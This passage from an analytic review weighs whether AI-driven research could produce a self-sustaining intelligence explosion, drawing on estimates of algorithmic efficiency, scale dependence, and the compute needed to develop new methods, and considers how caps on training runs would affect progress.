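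They set the returns to research effort at 1, because they put the growth of both efficiency and research effort at about threefold a year. For the last factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (2.72). They assume that a gain in efficiency raises the index as much as an equal increase in compute. One more point then requires about 1/6.5, or 15%, more efficiency and, with returns of 1, 15% more research effort. So each new point has to make research at least 15% more productive to supply the extra effort the next one requires.

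Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. They assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, didn't make engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold.

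The true average is probably lower than 9%, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also needs compute for experiments, which faster engineering doesn't provide. But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

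The threshold itself depends on the rate of efficiency improvement. Keeping their other numbers and changing only that rate gives:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Returns to research effort | Required gain per index point (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 64% |
| 3 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

A self-sustaining acceleration is a remote prospect if the rate is 1.3 a year, but the estimated 9% would already be enough for one if the rate is above about 7 a year.

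The other numbers shouldn't really stay the same, though. At 6.5 points for each factor of e, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would raise the index by 15 points a year. Training compute growing 4.5-fold a year would add another 10, for a total of 25. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained only about 15 points a year since April 2024. A threefold gain in efficiency would give a much closer total of 17, with 7 points from efficiency and 10 from compute. A tenfold gain therefore fits Epoch's finding only if compute has contributed very little lately. That is possible, since Ho thinks training compute hardly grew in the year before February 2026.

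Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, in which case the returns are lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure partly because spending on AI coding was probably still small compared with other research costs.

### Faster progress against scale dependence

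Two findings from earlier sections would change the estimated returns in opposite directions. In the February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho points out that some analyses of an intelligence explosion assumed efficiency gains of only 3-fold a year. If the real rate is 10-fold, the same research produced more progress than they assumed. Ho says this should raise the estimated returns several-fold, but under the growth-rate formula it only roughly doubles them, because ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3.

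Ho also notes that essentially all existing analyses leave out the growth of training runs as a source of progress. If a method saves more compute in larger runs, some of the measured progress came from building larger runs. An AI system doing research on a fixed amount of compute wouldn't make that part of the progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives an example in which progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute. The returns are then half as large, so an estimate of 1 falls to 0.5, and one of 2.1 falls to about 1, which is the threshold. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion.

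In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone trains a larger model.

Nobody claims that the real relationship is this strict. The evidence for scale dependence also comes mostly from tiny models and from one very large change, the replacement of LSTMs. Cunningham and colleagues say this evidence shows conclusively that the simple model is wrong. That conclusion is fair for the replacement of LSTMs but too strong for the methods developers are adding now.

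Gains from better data may avoid this problem. Ho suggests that an intelligence explosion could conceivably come from building better practice environments for reinforcement learning, which wouldn't require larger training runs. Forethought agrees that data wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion, but expects data to become harder to improve. Developers now improve their data partly by collecting what skilled people already know. Once AI systems surpass those people, they have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by a similar amount, which would lengthen the whole process but still allow each step to be faster than the last.

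After looking into these questions, Ho considers an intelligence explosion less likely than before, but doesn't think the compute bottleneck rules it out. Ho gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version with five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

### Can small experiments find methods for large runs?

The bottleneck would be stronger if researchers needed large runs even to discover good methods. Josephson concluded that they need them to find the methods that save the most compute. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a method can save far more in a large run than in a small one and still show a clear benefit in the small one. According to Greenblatt, the Transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and multi-query attention were all first developed with experiments of roughly 10^19 FLOP or less, about a ten-millionth of the compute in a frontier run.

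Independent figures support Greenblatt's claim about the Transformer. Peter Barnett at MIRI estimates that all the models trained for the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. One H100 chip running at the speed Meta achieved would need less than a day and a half to do that much computation.

A method's gain doesn't even have to be large in a small run, provided it grows predictably. Researchers can train a series of small models, fit a scaling law and extend it. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance this way, from runs a thousand times smaller. But extending a trend can go wrong. Muon's gain faded early, and HybridNorm broke down at 3 billion parameters. Greenblatt also concedes that three famous successes aren't a representative sample, since the biggest advances are probably the easiest to spot in a small test.

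Josephson had discussed a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who noted that progress hadn't slowed even though frontier runs had become too expensive for most researchers. Josephson answered that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. The laboratories may find most of their improvements through these experiments today, but that doesn't show that they couldn't find them with less compute.

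Even if Greenblatt is entirely right about discovery, the lower estimate of the returns still holds. Researchers can discover a method with little compute and still need a large run to get the large saving. If compute is fixed, each such method gives a gain at the existing size, and that gain doesn't grow afterwards. But the existing size is already enormous, so an AI research team at a leading company could use many methods that wouldn't help a small model.

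Cunningham and colleagues instead suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. If compute had stopped growing, nobody would gain much from a method that only helps at 100 times the current scale, and nobody could test it. Researchers would look for methods that get more out of the compute they have. Economists call this directed technical change. If this explanation is right, the past rate of progress at fixed compute underestimates how fast people, or AI systems, could make such progress if they concentrated on it.

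The NanoGPT speedrun is a small test of this idea. Its contestants aim at a fixed target on fixed hardware, and the FLOP needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year over the longer history that includes the contest. That is faster than the factor of 1.5 for Gundlach and colleagues' run at fixed compute, but much slower than a factor of 3. Most contestants take part as a hobby, though, and a whole industry working on the problem would presumably do better.

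AI agents haven't yet changed the outlook for progress. In METR's experiments with the speedrun, agents found cheap gains at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. People kept finding improvements at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1%. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy ideas and then get stuck.

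AI might also help with only some parts of training. Suppose two necessary steps each take half of the compute, and AI systems improve one until it needs almost none. Total compute can't fall by more than a factor of 2, however good they become at that step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth rather than one long acceleration. The clearest case is code that runs faster on the same chips, since its gains end at the chips' peak speed.

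### How much the choice of estimate matters

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, shows that the conclusion depends strongly on the efficiency rate. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, from efficiency, how much of that work they do with a given amount of compute. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve. Without gains in capability, the tasks that still require people limit progress, and without gains in efficiency, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

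Capability seems to be improving fast enough. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. After adjusting for the improvement that came from more training compute, the returns for capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

For efficiency, the returns are only 1.07. Tadepalli divides the pooled rate of 2.5-fold a year by the growth of research staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year (both as logarithms). Using one of the four pooled rates at a time gives very different answers:

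| Source of the efficiency rate | Yearly improvement | Returns for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models | 3.2 | 1.36 |
| Loss of language models | 2.7 | 1.15 |
| Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Scale-independent changes only | 1.1 | 0.10 |

Three of the four are just above the threshold, and the last is far below it. Dropping the last and keeping the relative weights of the rest would raise the average returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

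The last rate is too low for a world with fixed compute, because it excludes scale-dependent changes completely. The Transformer would have been a large improvement even if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The rate of 1.5 a year at that scale better measures how much scale dependence reduces progress, and the same formula then gives returns of about 0.47. That is still less than half of what an acceleration requires.

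Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying all the inputs. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of them, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and none of the fifth with the slowest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't a forecast, since it mostly reflects how wide the input ranges are.

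Efficiency in this model also differs from the training compute multiplier, because it measures how much compute an AI researcher needs to do its job rather than how much it took to train. The two can diverge, because a developer can train a small model for longer so that it takes less compute to run, or let a model write longer answers so that it needs less training. Tadepalli's average still gives half its weight to training-based rates, because the price trend comes from a small set of open models and covers only about a year and a half.

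Counting research effort differently could also reverse the answer. The 2.4-fold growth covers only staff. If research effort also includes the compute used for experiments, Tadepalli's upper figure for its growth is about 3.2-fold a year, and the returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

### A cap on training runs

Governments could slow AI down by limiting the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty that Forethought discusses, would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year, so it would also prohibit some AI research, although it acknowledges that such a ban would normally be a bad idea.

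The largest runs today use at least 10^26 FLOP. The times at the start of this section are therefore also the times until somebody could match a 10^26 FLOP model without breaking the cap. To keep the permitted capability constant instead, governments would have to lower the cap at the same rate:

| Yearly improvement | Cap needed after five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^21 |
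| 10 | 10^19 |

A single H100 chip can perform 10^19 operations in about eight hours of training, so no government could enforce a limit that low. Hardly anyone expects 10-fold gains to continue for five years in such small runs, but even in the middle row, the limit would end up low enough for a small laboratory to exceed.

Forethought argues that a cap on compute would last longer if algorithmic savings depend on scale. If most past savings grew with compute, the 3-fold rate is too high for a world where compute can't grow, and there is less reason to ban research.

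For example, suppose a new method's multiplier over current methods grows as compute to the power of 0.34, as the Transformer's over the LSTM seems to, and reaches 100 for a developer who trains with 10^26 FLOP. Someone who only wants to match today's 10^26 FLOP model needs a smaller run, where the multiplier is only 31. That run takes about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cap would still prevent it.

But some of the improvements behind fast catch-up progress work especially well in small runs. Strict data filtering probably helps most when a developer can't use much of the web anyway. Developers could also still use existing large models as teachers after the cap came into force. Small reasoning models that beat Llama 3.1 405B at mathematics and science probably used less than 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, even though Llama used 38 times the proposed limit. A cap would do more to delay capabilities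 that no existing model has, because developers would have no model to distil them from.

### Limiting research while compute grows

Other proposals would allow larger runs but slow research on algorithms. Forethought gives the example of *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Scale dependence makes this plan harder to carry out, because each undiscovered method becomes more valuable as runs grow.

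If a method's advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to, its compute savings factor would be about 110 times larger at 10^32 FLOP than at 10^26. A factor of 2 at the smaller size would become more than 200 at the larger. Researchers can easily miss a factor of 2, because a badly chosen learning rate can hide it or create a false one, as the optimizer retests showed, but even a careless researcher would notice a factor of 200. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a terrible version might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, so somebody would soon notice.

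The size of this effect depends on how typical the Transformer is. With the slope Tian and colleagues found for mixture-of-experts models, the same million-fold growth in compute would only quadruple the multiplier. Forethought also expects larger runs to lead to new kinds of methods that nobody could have found with smaller ones. That is plausible, and reasoning training may be an example, but it's hard to test in advance.

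### The compute behind 36 innovations

A cap could also slow research directly, since testing a new method takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates this compute for 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each method, Barnett added up the operations used in all the original paper's experiments and estimated the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

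| Method | Operations (FLOP) | Speed of the chips (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to split a model across chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

Barnett considers two caps that a government could impose, one on the operations a researcher performs in a given period, such as a month, and the other on the hardware anyone may own. A quarter of the methods took a negligible number of operations. ZeRO illustrates why Barnett considers both caps. Testing a method that only rearranges the same calculations doesn't require a full training run, but it may require many chips.

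Only a very strict cap of either kind would have stopped most of this research. About half of the 36 methods could still have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival countries. Josephson expects export controls to have more effect, because they would hinder the discovery of the few methods that matter most.

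Barnett counts methods without weighting them by how much compute they save, so losing half of the methods could mean losing almost none of the total saving or almost all of it. The Transformer would still have been developed under either cap. The case of the Chinchilla rule is less clear, since Hoffmann and colleagues needed many compute-heavy runs to find it, but developers under a strict cap would also have had less use for it.

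Barnett's figures also count only the published experiments, so the true compute is higher. They leave out failed attempts, earlier research that a method builds on, and later tests at larger scale, and they cover only pretraining methods that the developers of open models disclosed. However, researchers with less compute would have planned their experiments more carefully and stopped the unpromising ones sooner, which would have reduced the compute they needed.

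The compute used to develop new methods rose about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If that growth continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop, on the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips. A limit of 10^24 FLOP on a researcher's total operations could then begin to slow progress. The proposed treaty limits each training run, not the total, so a laboratory could still use far more than 10^24 FLOP across a series of permitted experiments.

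Barnett also expects scarcity to change what researchers look for. Under a strict cap, they would probably turn to methods that take little compute to develop and work well in small runs, and those methods would weaken the cap fastest.
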